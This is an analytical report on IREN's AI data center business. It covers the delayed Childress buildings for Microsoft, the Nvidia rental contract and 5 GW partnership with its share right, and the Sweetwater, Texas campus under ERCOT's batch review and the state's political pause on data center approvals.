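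The two dates in the first row are eight months apart, but they mark different milestones. The earlier date, which 24/7 Wall St. was still giving in November 2025, was for completing the data center. The later one is for a building with its GPUs installed and tested by Microsoft. Dell was not due to start delivering the GPUs until March 2026, so Microsoft could not have accepted Horizon 1 in 2025 even if the building had been ready. An August handover also fits the "through 2026" schedule in IREN's announcement. The contract presumably sets a more exact date for each tranche, but those dates are not public.

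IREN's record on the other three buildings is worse. When it reported its results on August 27, it was commissioning Horizon 2 (starting up and testing its systems), and Horizons 3 and 4 were in late-stage construction. More than three months later, it had not announced that Microsoft had accepted Horizon 2. IREN would have had to hand over all three in the last quarter of the year, after taking until August to hand over one.

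IREN told investors on a results call, transcribed in *IREN Limited*, that the hard part was now bringing GPUs online rather than signing deals, and Childress supports that claim.

### The target moves to January 2027

IREN published its July–September results after the stock market closed on November 5. In a filing that day, it moved the $4 billion ARR target to January 31, 2027, and warned that the customer's design change and the timing of suppliers' deliveries could extend the schedule to the end of February.

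IREN's release did not name the customer, but it is very likely Microsoft, which has reserved the largest block of unfinished capacity that was due in 2026. CNBC described the change as a networking equipment upgrade that moved the start of service for some capacity to January or February, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026).

If so, Microsoft caused part of the delay. The change could be reasonable, since a faster network might be worth more to Microsoft over five years than one or two extra months of use. It might also excuse IREN from some of the consequences of being late, because suppliers often get more time when a customer changes the order, but it is unknown whether this contract allows for that. Late deliveries from IREN's own suppliers are a more ordinary problem, and IREN has not disclosed how much of the delay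 comes from each cause.

Owning the whole site doesn't help IREN with either cause. It can start a building without a landlord's permission, but it still has to wait for switches from other companies and for a customer to settle on a design.

The new date looks ambitious because IREN has to put another $3 billion of ARR into service in less than three months to reach the target. In late August it had $1 billion in service, about half from Horizon 1 and half from Prince George. EconoTimes reported that the figure was still $1 billion in IREN's November results, although it had doubled since June.

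Horizons 2 to 4 would supply nearly $1.5 billion of this, about half. Most of the rest would have to come from Mackenzie, the new GB300s at Prince George and the first refitted halls at Childress. IREN would therefore miss the target if Childress alone ran late.

According to EconoTimes, IREN said that contracts and funding were in place for the full amount, subject to conditions. The main uncertainty is therefore construction, installation and testing. A one-month delay is small for a project of this size. A more useful test will be whether Microsoft accepts Horizon 2 in the next few weeks, because the other two buildings come after it.

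### What Microsoft said and what the press reported

In late October, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that delays in outside data center capacity had disrupted the company's spending plans. Microsoft did not name IREN. It was the third results call on which Hood had raised the problem, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, a Hong Kong newspaper report. The paper put Microsoft's capital spending for July–September at about $5 billion less than expected, because data center capacity it had planned to rent was not ready. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian trade report, instead described the $5 billion as a cut to the full-year forecast. Microsoft attributed the reduction to late capacity, not weaker demand.

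The Information, a technology news site, made the connection to Childress. It cited people familiar with the matter who identified IREN as one of the late suppliers and said its delays had led Microsoft to postpone spending planned for July–September. The site could not establish how much of the $5 billion was due to IREN.

Microsoft includes some long leases in its capital spending when they begin, and a single Horizon building is worth about $2.4 billion in payments over five years. If Microsoft treats the contract that way, and had expected to take over one more building by the end of September, Childress could explain up to half of the shortfall. The actual share would be lower, because companies record leases at less than the sum of the future payments.

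Bloomberg reported that some senior Microsoft executives had "buyer's remorse" about their deals with neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. It also reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of projects by IREN, Nebius and Nscale, withdrawing from some it considered risky, and debating whether to sign more deals. EconoTimes reported on November 7 that IREN and Microsoft had revised the Texas schedule the week before, that completion could slip by weeks or months, and that there was concern about wiring at the unfinished site. It did not establish whether the wiring was defective or just unfinished.

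Microsoft's known withdrawals involve Nscale, a British company. Microsoft had left three Nscale projects, according to the Chinese financial news outlet 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026). One was a British data center that had been waiting for its grid connection. Microsoft also turned down an optional 700 MW expansion at Nscale's Texas campus but kept its existing agreement there, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026).

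IREN's position is stronger than Nscale's was in those cases. Childress has its grid connection, and Microsoft is already using one of the buildings and has made prepayments that tie it to the project. A review could still make Microsoft less willing to sign another contract, which would matter more for the sites IREN hasn't built yet than for Childress.

A Microsoft spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the reports, telling reporters that large infrastructure plans change as circumstances do. IREN did not comment on the reports. In its November 5 filing, IREN acknowledged that part of its capacity would be late, but it did not name the customer or mention a Microsoft review.

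### The share price on November 5

IREN's shares fell 17.0% on November 5, the day these reports spread. The fall can't have been a reaction to the new ARR date, because IREN published that date after the market closed. The next day, when investors could read IREN's own account of the delay, the shares rose 20.0% to $21.64, seven cents below their price before the fall.

Part of IREN's fall on November 5 reflected a wider market decline. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, was down 3.9% at one point that day, according to Moadel's *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay* (2026). IREN lost much more, but shares in companies like it usually move much more than the index.

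Other neoclouds make a better comparison. Moadel reported that shortly after trading opened, IREN was down 9%, Nebius 11% and CoreWeave 7%. CoreWeave also supplies Microsoft but was not among the three companies in the reported review, so perhaps two percentage points of IREN's early decline were specific to IREN. By the close, IREN's decline had nearly doubled. Nebius, the other listed company in the reported review, fell roughly 20%, so the reports probably contributed to both declines.

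Over a longer period, the effect of the Childress delay on IREN's share price is hard to see, because investors had turned against AI cloud companies as a group. From September 30 to November 6, IREN fell 47.1%, CoreWeave 46.7% and Nebius 45.1%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, while the broader Nasdaq Composite lost 8.5%.

After the results, the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald still recommended IREN's shares but cut its price target from $99 to $47. It found that IREN had done better than expected financially but worse on timing.

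## The May 2026 agreement with Nvidia

IREN and Nvidia announced two deals on May 7, 2026. In the first, Nvidia agreed to pay about $3.4 billion over five years to rent GPUs at Childress for its own use. In the second, the companies said they intend to support up to 5 GW of data centers built around Nvidia's hardware, and IREN gave Nvidia the right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares. The second deal does not commit Nvidia to paying IREN a stated sum.

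People mixed up the 60 MW at Childress and the 5 GW from the start. On IREN's results call that day, an analyst asked how the company would finance the new Nvidia deal, which he took to be "around five gigawatts". Anthony Lewis, the finance chief, answered about the 60 MW, and Daniel Roberts then had to answer separately about the 5 GW, which is more than 80 times as much power.

| | Rental contract | 5 GW partnership |
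|---|---|---|
| Size | About 60 MW | Up to 5,000 MW |
| What Nvidia must do | Pay about $3.4 billion over five years | No stated purchase, loan or investment |
| What IREN must do | Buy, install and run the GPUs | Sell Nvidia up to 30 million shares at $70 each if it asks, once it meets the conditions |
| Start | Early 2027 | No date for the 5 GW |

### The $3.4 billion contract

IREN will install air-cooled Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in its old mining halls at Childress and rent them to Nvidia. Nvidia will pay IREN an average of $680 million a year, or about $11.3 million per gross megawatt. Microsoft pays about $6.5 million per gross megawatt on the same campus.

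Most of that gap comes from the type of chip. IREN hasn't disclosed how many GPUs Nvidia is renting, but at the density IREN planned for its other air-cooled halls, 60 MW would hold about 25,000. At that number, Nvidia would be paying around $3.10 an hour for each GPU, only slightly more than Microsoft's $2.90. An air-cooled GPU needs about 2.4 kilowatts and each of Microsoft's needs 3.9, so IREN can rent out many more air-cooled GPUs for the same power.

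Later in May, IREN agreed to buy the GPUs, along with their servers, storage and network, from Dell for about $1.6 billion. It has to pay for each batch within 30 days of shipping, and the parent company guaranteed the payments unconditionally, as it had for Microsoft's GPUs. IREN may therefore have to pay for chips some months before they earn anything. When IREN announced the purchase, it was still arranging a loan to cover the cost.

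On the same assumptions as for the Microsoft contract, the deal looks good for IREN. If direct costs take 14% of revenue, about $585 million a year remains, which would pay for the equipment in a little under three years, compared with about three and a half for the Microsoft contract. Over five years, about $1.3 billion would remain after paying for the equipment, to cover interest, overheads, the refit and profit. Lewis expected the refit to cost comparatively little, whereas the Microsoft contract also has to pay for four new buildings. Direct costs may exceed 14%, though, because IREN has to provide more support under this contract than if it only rented out machines.

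The contract also made IREN's target for the end of 2026 look closer than it was. In May, the company had contracts for $2.4 billion of the $3.7 billion of ARR it was targeting, and still had to find customers for the other $1.3 billion. It reported $3.1 billion of ARR under contract, but according to the notes in its release, that figure includes $0.7 billion from Nvidia, which was not due to start until 2027 and is not part of the target. Subtracting the reported figure from the target gives a gap of only $0.6 billion, and one analyst on the call put the gap at about $0.5 billion.

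### Mirantis and the managed service

Nvidia's contract is for a "managed service", in which the supplier provides the GPUs, sets up the software, watches for faults and helps the customer's staff when something breaks. A customer that rents GPUs as "bare metal" gets the machines and installs most of the software itself. A large cloud company can do much of this setup and support itself, but a bank or a young AI company may not want to.

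IREN had little experience of this kind of work, so it bought Mirantis, a company that makes software for running clouds. Roberts told investors on the May call that Mirantis had joined IREN that week, bringing 650 engineers, operators and support staff. He said it had served more than 1,500 business customers over more than a decade.

Its main product for AI, k0rdent AI, lets an operator manage three common ways of sharing out computers from one place: bare metal, virtual machines and Kubernetes. Virtual machines divide a physical computer into several that behave as separate machines. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system that spreads programs across many machines and restarts the programs when they fail. An operator with tens of thousands of GPUs needs software like this because some GPUs will always be failing, and staff can't reassign every job by hand.

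IREN expects Mirantis to play a central part in serving Nvidia. That would be a demanding first test, because Nvidia designs the chips and knows how they should perform. Mirantis had already worked with Nvidia as a founding software partner in its AI Cloud Ready program.

The longer-term purpose is to find more customers. Nearly all of IREN's contracted revenue in May came from Microsoft, Nvidia and the customers at Prince George, with Microsoft accounting for about 60%. Mirantis brings staff who are used to serving many smaller businesses. Those businesses may not want to rent IREN's GPUs, since a company that buys cloud software doesn't necessarily need a large AI cluster.

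Mirantis also adds costs before it adds much AI revenue. IREN's overheads rose by more than half in April–June 2026, when the 650 people joined, and their pay probably explains part of the increase.

### What the 5 GW partnership commits the companies to

The partnership is much looser than the rental contract. In a joint press release, Nvidia and IREN said they "intend to support" the deployment of up to 5 GW across IREN's sites "over time" (NVIDIA, 2026). They also plan to work together on data centers for AI companies, startups and other businesses. They expect to focus on Sweetwater in Texas, which would showcase Nvidia's data center design.

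The release gives no construction schedule or minimum number of megawatts. Because it says "up to" 5 GW, the companies could build only 1 GW and still be within its wording. Nvidia did not announce that it would rent the 5 GW, pay for the buildings, reserve chips for IREN or guarantee that there would be customers, and IREN did not announce an order for 5 GW of chips.

A partnership like this can still help IREN, because Nvidia wants places to install its chips and knows which AI companies are looking for computing power. If Nvidia sends some of them to IREN, they may sign contracts that IREN can borrow against. Lenders would rely on those contracts, because a statement of intent gives them no payments to collect.

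### Nvidia's DSX design

The 5 GW is to be "DSX-aligned". DSX is Nvidia's reference design for what it calls an AI factory, a large data center built to train and run AI models. A reference design is a set of plans that other companies can copy and adapt. DSX covers how the chips, network, software and power supply should fit together and how to operate them.

When a server used a few hundred watts, a chipmaker could leave the design of the building to its owner. Nvidia now has a reason to get involved, because the pipes, wiring and network in a liquid-cooled hall have to suit the chips, and the developer has to choose them long before the chips arrive. IREN is designing the first data centers at Sweetwater for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia knows what its next chips will need, so a developer that works closely with it is less likely to build a hall that can't support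 them.

A common design may also save time by avoiding late changes like the one that delayed part of IREN's 2026 program. If many customers accept the same layout, IREN can start a building with less risk that the eventual tenant will want something different. A customer as large as Microsoft may still insist on its own network design.

The design helps Nvidia keep customers. An owner who has built everything around one company's racks will find it expensive to switch to another's. That expense matters less to IREN than it would to some developers, because its AI business already runs on Nvidia's chips.

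DSX also lets a data center vary its power use. Utilities including Constellation Energy and ENGIE are working with Nvidia on this, and in an early test Nscale cut its GPUs' power use by 25% in response to a signal from the grid, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Pushes Beyond Data Centers Into Energy, Robotics, and Quantum* (2026). If the four Horizon buildings for Microsoft could do the same, they would free as much as 50 MW when the grid was short of power.

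That would restore some of the flexibility that IREN is giving up by leaving Bitcoin, although a 25% cut still leaves most of the load on the grid. Cutting power also slows customers' work, so they have to agree to it, presumably for a lower price. A grid operator may still be more willing to connect a large user that can reduce its demand on the days when the grid is most strained. One early test by another company doesn't show how much of this IREN's customers would accept.

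### How the share right grows to 30 million shares

As part of the partnership, IREN gave Nvidia the right, but not the obligation, to buy up to 30 million new shares at $70 each within five years. Buying all of them would cost Nvidia $2.1 billion. The securities purchase agreement allows for adjustments to the number of shares and is subject to regulatory limits.

Nvidia's right to buy shares vests, or becomes usable, as IREN installs Nvidia GPUs at its sites. Roberts told investors that it vests fully only when IREN has deployed 600,000 of them. If it vests evenly, each GPU lets Nvidia buy another 50 shares for a total of $3,500, but it may instead vest in a few large steps.

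IREN could reach 600,000 GPUs with much less than 5 GW. Its plan for 2026 was to run 150,000 GPUs on 480 MW, which works out to 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 600,000 need 1.92 GW, or 38% of the 5 GW. The answer changes with the type of chip:

| Gross power per GPU | Where the figure comes from | Power for 600,000 GPUs |
|---:|---|---:|
| 2.4 kW | IREN's air-cooled halls | 1.5 GW |
| 3.2 kW | IREN's whole plan for 2026 | 1.9 GW |
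| 3.9 kW | Horizons 1 to 4, for Microsoft | 2.3 GW |
| 4.8 kW | A future mix needing 50% more than the 2026 plan | 2.9 GW |
| 8.3 kW | The level at which 600,000 GPUs would fill 5 GW | 5.0 GW |

Nvidia's newer chips have tended to use more power, so the final figure will probably be above 1.9 GW. But 600,000 GPUs would use the whole 5 GW only if IREN's average power per GPU rose to about 2.6 times the 2026 level.

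The count also depends on how the agreement defines a GPU. A Blackwell GPU combines two large pieces of silicon in one package, and future packages may contain more. IREN counts each package as one GPU in its published totals. If the agreement counted each piece of silicon separately, Nvidia would get its full right after half as many packages, which would need half the power.

If each chip needs 3.2 kilowatts, Nvidia could gain its full right to IREN shares without IREN building anything in Oklahoma or Spain. Childress and British Columbia together have 910 MW, and about half of Sweetwater would supply the rest. Growth beyond that would still bring Nvidia chip sales, but it would not entitle Nvidia to more shares.

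The time limit on Nvidia's right to buy shares, which expires around May 2031, may matter more than the power IREN needs. IREN's published plan for 2027 would bring its capacity to 1,210 MW, enough for about 380,000 GPUs at the 2026 rate of power per GPU. The remaining 220,000 would need about 700 MW more. If IREN had installed only half of the 600,000 GPUs by the time the right expired, and the right grows evenly with the number installed, Nvidia could buy at most 15 million shares.

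### Why the $2.1 billion is not cash in hand

The share right requires IREN to sell shares if Nvidia meets the conditions and wants them, but Nvidia doesn't have to buy any. Some coverage has wrongly treated the right as money that Nvidia has promised to IREN. Jadeja (2026), in *Could IREN Become the Next Nvidia-Backed AI Winner?*, described it as "a direct NVIDIA investment commitment". IREN's own wording has contributed to this mistake. Roberts spoke on the May call of "the NVIDIA investment", although the legal notes in Nvidia's release refer to "investment rights".

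Recent share prices are also far too low for the right to be worth using. IREN's shares closed at $56.85 on the day of the deal, so they had to rise by 23% to reach $70. On November 5 they closed at $18.03. Thirty million shares were then worth $541 million, about a quarter of the $2.1 billion that Nvidia would have had to pay IREN for them. By midday on November 24 the price had fallen to $12.46, according to *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally* (Moadel, 2026). It would have to rise to more than five times that level to reach $70.

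Nvidia loses nothing by waiting, and the right still has some value because IREN's share price is volatile and more than four years remain. If the price reached $100 and the right had fully vested, Nvidia could pay $2.1 billion for shares worth $3 billion.

Nvidia has a financial reason to buy IREN shares at $70 only when the market price is higher, and IREN could then probably sell new shares to other investors for more than $70. When the share price is low and money is scarce, the right brings in nothing. This makes it a poor way to finance construction, though it may be a sensible way to reward a partner. Existing shareholders give up part of any large gain in the share price, and in return Nvidia has more reason to help IREN grow.

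Even if Nvidia bought all the shares, its $2.1 billion would cover less than 5% of the cost of equipment for 600,000 GPUs. The equipment for Microsoft's contract costs about $75,000 per GPU. At that price, 600,000 GPUs would cost $45 billion, excluding buildings.

In May, Roberts told analysts that IREN would raise funds gradually, borrow against customer contracts and reinvest its revenue. He did not present the share right as the plan's main source of money. The plan depends on lenders and investors remaining willing to provide funds, and conditions have worsened since May. On the November 5 results call, Roberts acknowledged that "capital markets have become more selective in the last few weeks", Moadel reported. Moadel put IREN's unfunded spending at $6 billion, nearly three times what the whole share right could bring in.

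### Is Nvidia funding its own customers?

Critics argue that Nvidia invests in companies that then spend the money on its chips. The chip sales are real, but demand looks stronger than it would if customers had to raise all their money elsewhere. If the customers fail, Nvidia loses both its investment and future sales. The equipment maker Lucent took a similar risk during the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when it lent heavily to young phone and internet companies so that they could buy its products. Many went bankrupt, and Lucent lost the loans and the customers.

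Roberts answered this kind of objection in advance when he presented the deal. He argued that the share right is "not a passive financial investment", because Nvidia gets it only as IREN installs the chips. The order of events supports him. In the arrangement that critics object to, the supplier's money arrives first and pays for the equipment. Here IREN has to find the money, buy the GPUs and install them before Nvidia can buy the corresponding shares, so Nvidia's payment for the shares can't fund those GPUs.

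IREN's financing up to August also seems to have come mainly from sources other than Nvidia. Lenders and Microsoft are paying for nearly all of the GPUs for Microsoft. Blue Owl and PIMCO, two large American investment firms, led the financing for Mackenzie. IREN says that, with customer prepayments, it raised more than the GPUs cost, leaving some money for the data centers.

But Roberts's reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The right depends on how many Nvidia chips IREN installs, and Nvidia profits from selling those chips whether or not IREN makes money from them. The rule, as he described it, doesn't require the GPUs to have paying customers. A condition based on IREN's revenue from outside customers would have been better evidence of real demand.

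The $3.4 billion rental contract is a clearer case of Nvidia's money returning to Nvidia. Dell gets the GPUs from Nvidia and sells them to IREN as part of the $1.6 billion order, and IREN rents them back to Nvidia. Part of Nvidia's rent therefore covers the price of its own chips. The order isn't independent demand for Nvidia's products, since Nvidia is the final user.

The contract still has an ordinary business purpose. Nvidia needs computers for its own work, and although it makes the chips, it also needs a building, a grid connection and staff to run them. Renting provides all of these without Nvidia paying upfront, while IREN and its lenders take on the cost of the equipment. Nvidia is also paying for a service it receives, so the deal is closer to a carmaker leasing back some of its own vans than to Lucent's loans.

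Nvidia's creditworthiness may be helping IREN more than its cash. Lenders are likely to charge less for a loan that IREN will repay from Nvidia's rent, as they did for the Microsoft contract. A large customer's contract normally has this effect, but Nvidia is also the supplier, and its promise to pay rent makes it easier for IREN to borrow the money to buy Nvidia's chips.

The objection would become much stronger if Nvidia lent IREN money directly or guaranteed its loans. In May, Roberts said other kinds of support from Nvidia were "being discussed to the extent that we need them". He also said the capital markets were open at the time, so IREN needed such help less than it did by November.

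## Sweetwater, Texas: 2 GW and the state's review of grid connections

Sweetwater, in West Texas, is the largest site in IREN's 5 GW plan, with 2,000 MW of planned grid capacity. IREN and Nvidia expect to concentrate their partnership there, but no computers were running at the site in early December 2026. IREN had a live substation, a first group of data centers under construction, and a conditional place in a statewide grid study. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had paused that study in August on the governor's orders. In November the governor lost re-election to a candidate who had promised a stricter pause.

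### Two sites in Fisher County

The campus has two sites in Fisher County, outside the town of Sweetwater. Sweetwater 1 covers 1,700 acres and Sweetwater 2 covers 500, according to w.media's *IREN granted conditional Base Load status for 2 GW Texas campus* (2026), which together is about two and a half times the size of New York's Central Park. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Iren Powers up Initial Phase of Sweetwater Data Center Campus* that IREN plans to connect the sites with a direct fiber loop. This could allow computers on both sites to serve the same customer.

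| Part of the campus | Gross MW | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| Sweetwater 1, first phase | 300 | Under construction, due in October–December 2027 |
| Sweetwater 1, the rest | 1,100 | Substation live, data centers planned for 2028 or later |
| Sweetwater 2 | 600 | Substation due in late 2027 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | |

The first phase at Sweetwater will have 200 MW of IT capacity, the same as the four Horizon buildings for Microsoft. That is about 40% of the capacity IREN planned, as of May, to add in its 2027 phase, so a delay at Sweetwater would hurt that target more than a delay at Canal Flats would.

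Revenue will probably start some months after the delivery date. At Horizon 1, Microsoft accepted the computers about eight months after the building was due to be finished. With a similar gap, Sweetwater's first customers would start paying in mid-2028.

### What the live substation gives IREN

IREN (2026) announced on May 1 that it had energized Sweetwater 1, connecting the site's high-voltage substation to the ERCOT grid. Daniel Roberts said the work was on schedule. IREN can now connect each data center as it finishes the building.

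IREN has an advantage at Sweetwater 1 because it has already been through the wait for large transformers and circuit breakers, which can take years to arrive. A developer that starts building today without a grid connection may finish its data center before it has the power to run it.

But the 1,400 MW is the connection's capacity. The site currently uses little more electricity than the construction crews need. IREN expects the site's use to increase in stages as it completes the data centers. The data centers under construction account for only 300 MW, about a fifth of that capacity.

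### Why ERCOT began studying projects in batches

Texas utilities used to study large connection requests mostly one at a time. This works well enough when requests are rare.

Studying each project separately works badly when neighboring developers all want the same spare capacity. Suppose a line can carry another 500 MW, and three developers each ask for 400 MW. Each project fits on its own, but the line can't serve any two of them. Engineers could assume the first developer will build and tell the second to pay for an upgrade. If the first then drops out, they have to redo the second developer's study, and probably the third's.

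By 2026 there were far too many requests for this approach. In figures from July 28, ERCOT (2026) counted about 205 GW of projects eligible for its first batch. It excluded another 274 GW that had no qualifying study and 20 GW whose developers had not supplied a required computer model. Together, these requests come to almost 500 GW, on a grid where demand peaked at about 85 GW in August 2023. Developers will never build most of these projects, and some have probably requested power in several places while intending to use only one.

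ERCOT worked out the new process in workshops that drew an average of about 500 people. Its board adopted the rules on June 2, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, approved them on June 18, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). The first round, Batch Zero, is a one-time study of projects of at least 75 MW that were already seeking a connection. Its original timetable was:

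1. By July 10, developers submitted a "dynamic model", which shows how a data center's power use would respond to a disturbance on the grid. The remaining documents were due by July 24, and the rules allowed no extensions.
2. By August 7, ERCOT was to decide which projects it had already studied enough and which still needed a place in the batch study.
3. By April 9, 2027, ERCOT is to publish the results of the study, which covers all the projects together.
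4. Developers then sign connection agreements that meet ERCOT's requirements.
5. ERCOT runs a second study, the Refinement Study, to identify the specific lines and equipment that the committed projects need. It is to submit the final report by June 1, 2027, according to Willkie's *ERCOT Approves Implementing New Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), a law firm's summary.

Before a project can draw power, ERCOT still has to include it in a quarterly study of whether the grid would remain stable, and then approve its energization.

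Many developers struggled with the technical requirements. By August 20, ERCOT had reviewed 290 dynamic models and found about 18% acceptable on first review. Developers had 24 days to fix a deficient model.

### What "Base Load" status is worth

*What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that ERCOT puts each project in one of three groups. "Base Load" projects have already had enough study, "Studied Load" projects need more study in Batch Zero, and the rest don't qualify. "Base Load" here means demand that engineers put into their model of the grid before they test anything else. It is unrelated to "baseload" power plants, which run around the clock.

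For example, suppose the lines in an area can serve 1,000 MW of new demand. If 700 MW of projects have Base Load status, the engineers count that capacity as used, and Studied Load projects have to share the remaining 300 MW, however much they asked for. ERCOT also calls Studied Load "allocated load" because the study determines how much power each project can have and when.

Base Load status would therefore spare Sweetwater from competing in the batch for its 2,000 MW. Without it, IREN would have to wait until April to learn how much power it could count on, and until then would have trouble promising a customer a date.

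Sweetwater's status is not unusual. About 65 GW of the eligible projects were in the Base Load group in July, and IREN's share is about 3%. If developers built all 65 GW, they would add demand equal to about three quarters of the grid's 2023 peak. Base Load status covers whether the grid can carry power to a site, but doesn't require anyone to build the power plants to supply it.

### IREN's announcement and the conditions

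On September 8, IREN (2026) published a release with the headline "IREN's 2GW Sweetwater Hub Included as Base Load in ERCOT Batch Zero". In the first sentence, IREN described Sweetwater as "conditionally included", and further down it added that ERCOT's classifications were still subject to further approvals. In November, IREN called the status "conditional inclusion", which was more accurate than the September headline and did not reflect any loss of status since then.

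Other developers received the same kind of status, including Ionic Digital, which also has a campus in West Texas. ERCOT provisionally classified Ionic's 466 MW expansion as Base Load, subject to ERCOT's verification and the commission's oversight, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Gets Provisional ERCOT Status for 466-MW Texas Expansion*.

The conditions come from ERCOT's response to the governor's order. In a presentation to the commission on August 20, ERCOT (2026) said it would classify projects conditionally by August 31 and verify them before finalizing the classifications. It would disqualify any project that fails verification or doesn't respond, but developers would first get a chance to explain inconsistencies.

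Projects can qualify as Base Load in several ways, and the evidence depends on which one applies. A project that isn't yet energized may have to show that:

- the developer controls the land, through a deed, lease, purchase agreement or option;
- it has ordered equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive;
- it has told the utility to start building the connection;
- it has binding contracts with a general contractor and a substation contractor;
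- it has posted financial security and paid its share of the connection cost;
- somebody has committed to using the power.

The last requirement may be easier for IREN than for some of its competitors. A developer that plans to rent out an empty building has to show a binding contract with the company that will use the electricity, while one that will use the power itself can show its own supply agreement or similar proof. IREN owns and runs the computers in its AI cloud, so it can probably qualify without signing a customer for all 2,000 MW. Base Load status is therefore poor evidence of demand for IREN's computers.

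The route IREN used for each site is not public. If Sweetwater 2 has to meet the full list, IREN must already have committed substantial money to it. IREN's November wording shows that ERCOT hadn't finished checking.

IREN also said in September that Batch Zero included other large projects beyond those in its 5 GW. It plans to announce them only after it signs grid connection agreements, which seems to be when it counts power as secured. Sweetwater shows the limits of that method, since IREN had signed agreements for both sites by mid-2025 and still had to meet new conditions in 2026.

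### Governor Abbott's order of August 3

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had spent years attracting data centers to Texas. In November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development" at an event with Google. By the summer of 2026, many rural residents were objecting to the data centers' use of power and water, and Abbott was running for reelection. At a campaign stop on June 30, he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and an end to the tax break for data centers, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026).

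On August 3, Abbott directed ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before letting it proceed. Developers that did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could be denied access to the grid, Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The same day, ERCOT held back the classifications due on August 7 and stopped approving the energization of data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more, according to its notice to the industry, *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026).

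The audit had two parts. In the eligibility check, ERCOT examined whether projects in Batch Zero met the technical and financial requirements for inclusion. A separate "community impact review" covered each project's effects on the people around it, and also included projects of 25 to 75 MW. The survey covered more than 400 projects (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). ERCOT published the questions on September 18.

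By August 10, the data center company Skybox and the Bitcoin miner Mara had publicly committed to Abbott's standards, and power companies had endorsed ERCOT's batch process, according to Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*. Developers with well-advanced projects had a reason to accept the audit, since it might remove speculative competitors.

Estimates of the delay depend on which projects are counted. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that 49.8 GW was delayed. ERCOT counted 17 data centers and crypto mines that would be waiting only for its approval to energize by the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand over five years was 6.6 GW, about 13% of BloombergNEF's figure. Most of the other projects still had studies, contracts or construction to finish, so a few months' pause may have had little effect on them.

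To limit the damage to projects due to connect in early 2027, ERCOT asked the commission to let conditionally classified projects into the quarterly stability studies, because a project that misses one can't energize on time. Six projects totaling about 2 GW were in line for the August study, and up to 17 totaling 6.9 GW for the November one. ERCOT did not ask to move the April 9 date for the Batch Zero results but warned that it didn't yet know how the pause would affect the timetable.

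Abbott extended the restrictions on September 21. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to issue no permits to data center projects until they had completed ERCOT's audit and one by the state's water agency. TCEQ issues permits for air pollution and for stormwater runoff from construction sites, so the order affected building work as well as grid connections. In October, however, two advocacy groups found that TCEQ's automated system had continued to approve some construction permits. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and required paper applications.

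The audit was still unfinished on December 6. ERCOT had responses from 433 of 465 projects by November 5. It planned to publish its findings on December 10, and the commission was to discuss them a week later. TCEQ had already resumed issuing permits by November 16, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information.

The pause on new grid connections probably remained in place. In August, ERCOT tied the pause to completion of the eligibility check, and ERCOT had not announced a change by December 6. IREN's conditional status at Sweetwater depends on the same check.

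### The election and a possible moratorium

Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott on November 3 and became the first Democrat elected governor of Texas since 1990, according to Scripps News' *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026). She had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data center approvals. She called Abbott's temporary version "a scam" and predicted he would lift it right after the election, which is roughly what happened with the permits.

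Hinojosa's pledge leaves unclear how long the moratorium would last. Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, described it as lasting until the Legislature meets in January. But the session opens on January 12 and Hinojosa takes office on January 19, so that moratorium would end before she could start it. In a television interview before the election, she said she wanted it to last until lawmakers had passed new protections. The regular session can run until the end of May, and most bills it passes will take effect on September 1, so this version could last more than seven months.

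It's also unclear what she would stop. In the same interview she applied the moratorium to "any new permits", which might cover only new projects or could also include new buildings on land that already has power. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists the laws she wants to see first. Developers would have to hire skilled union labor, stop using nondisclosure agreements, and prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water. Communities would also get a say in where data centers go.

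Hinojosa could act before any of this becomes law. A governor can withdraw or replace a predecessor's directives and choose who chairs the electricity commission and TCEQ. A letter from Abbott was enough to make ERCOT stop approving new connections within hours. A developer might challenge a longer freeze in court, but even a successful challenge would take time.

She has sounded more conciliatory since winning, telling CNN that she didn't hate data centers, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas". This leaves room for a settlement in which developers pay more but can still build. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's decision to resume permits had made an early settlement less likely, because other Democrats would press her to take a firm stand.

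Voters have given her little reason to drop the issue. In an August poll of registered Texas voters, 57% opposed having a data center in their community and 30% supported it. Developers cannot easily avoid opposition by leaving Texas, either. On election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and in 40 of them they favored restrictions or opposed development.

IREN is heavily exposed to Texas politics. Childress and Sweetwater have 2,750 MW between them, more than half of the 5 GW.

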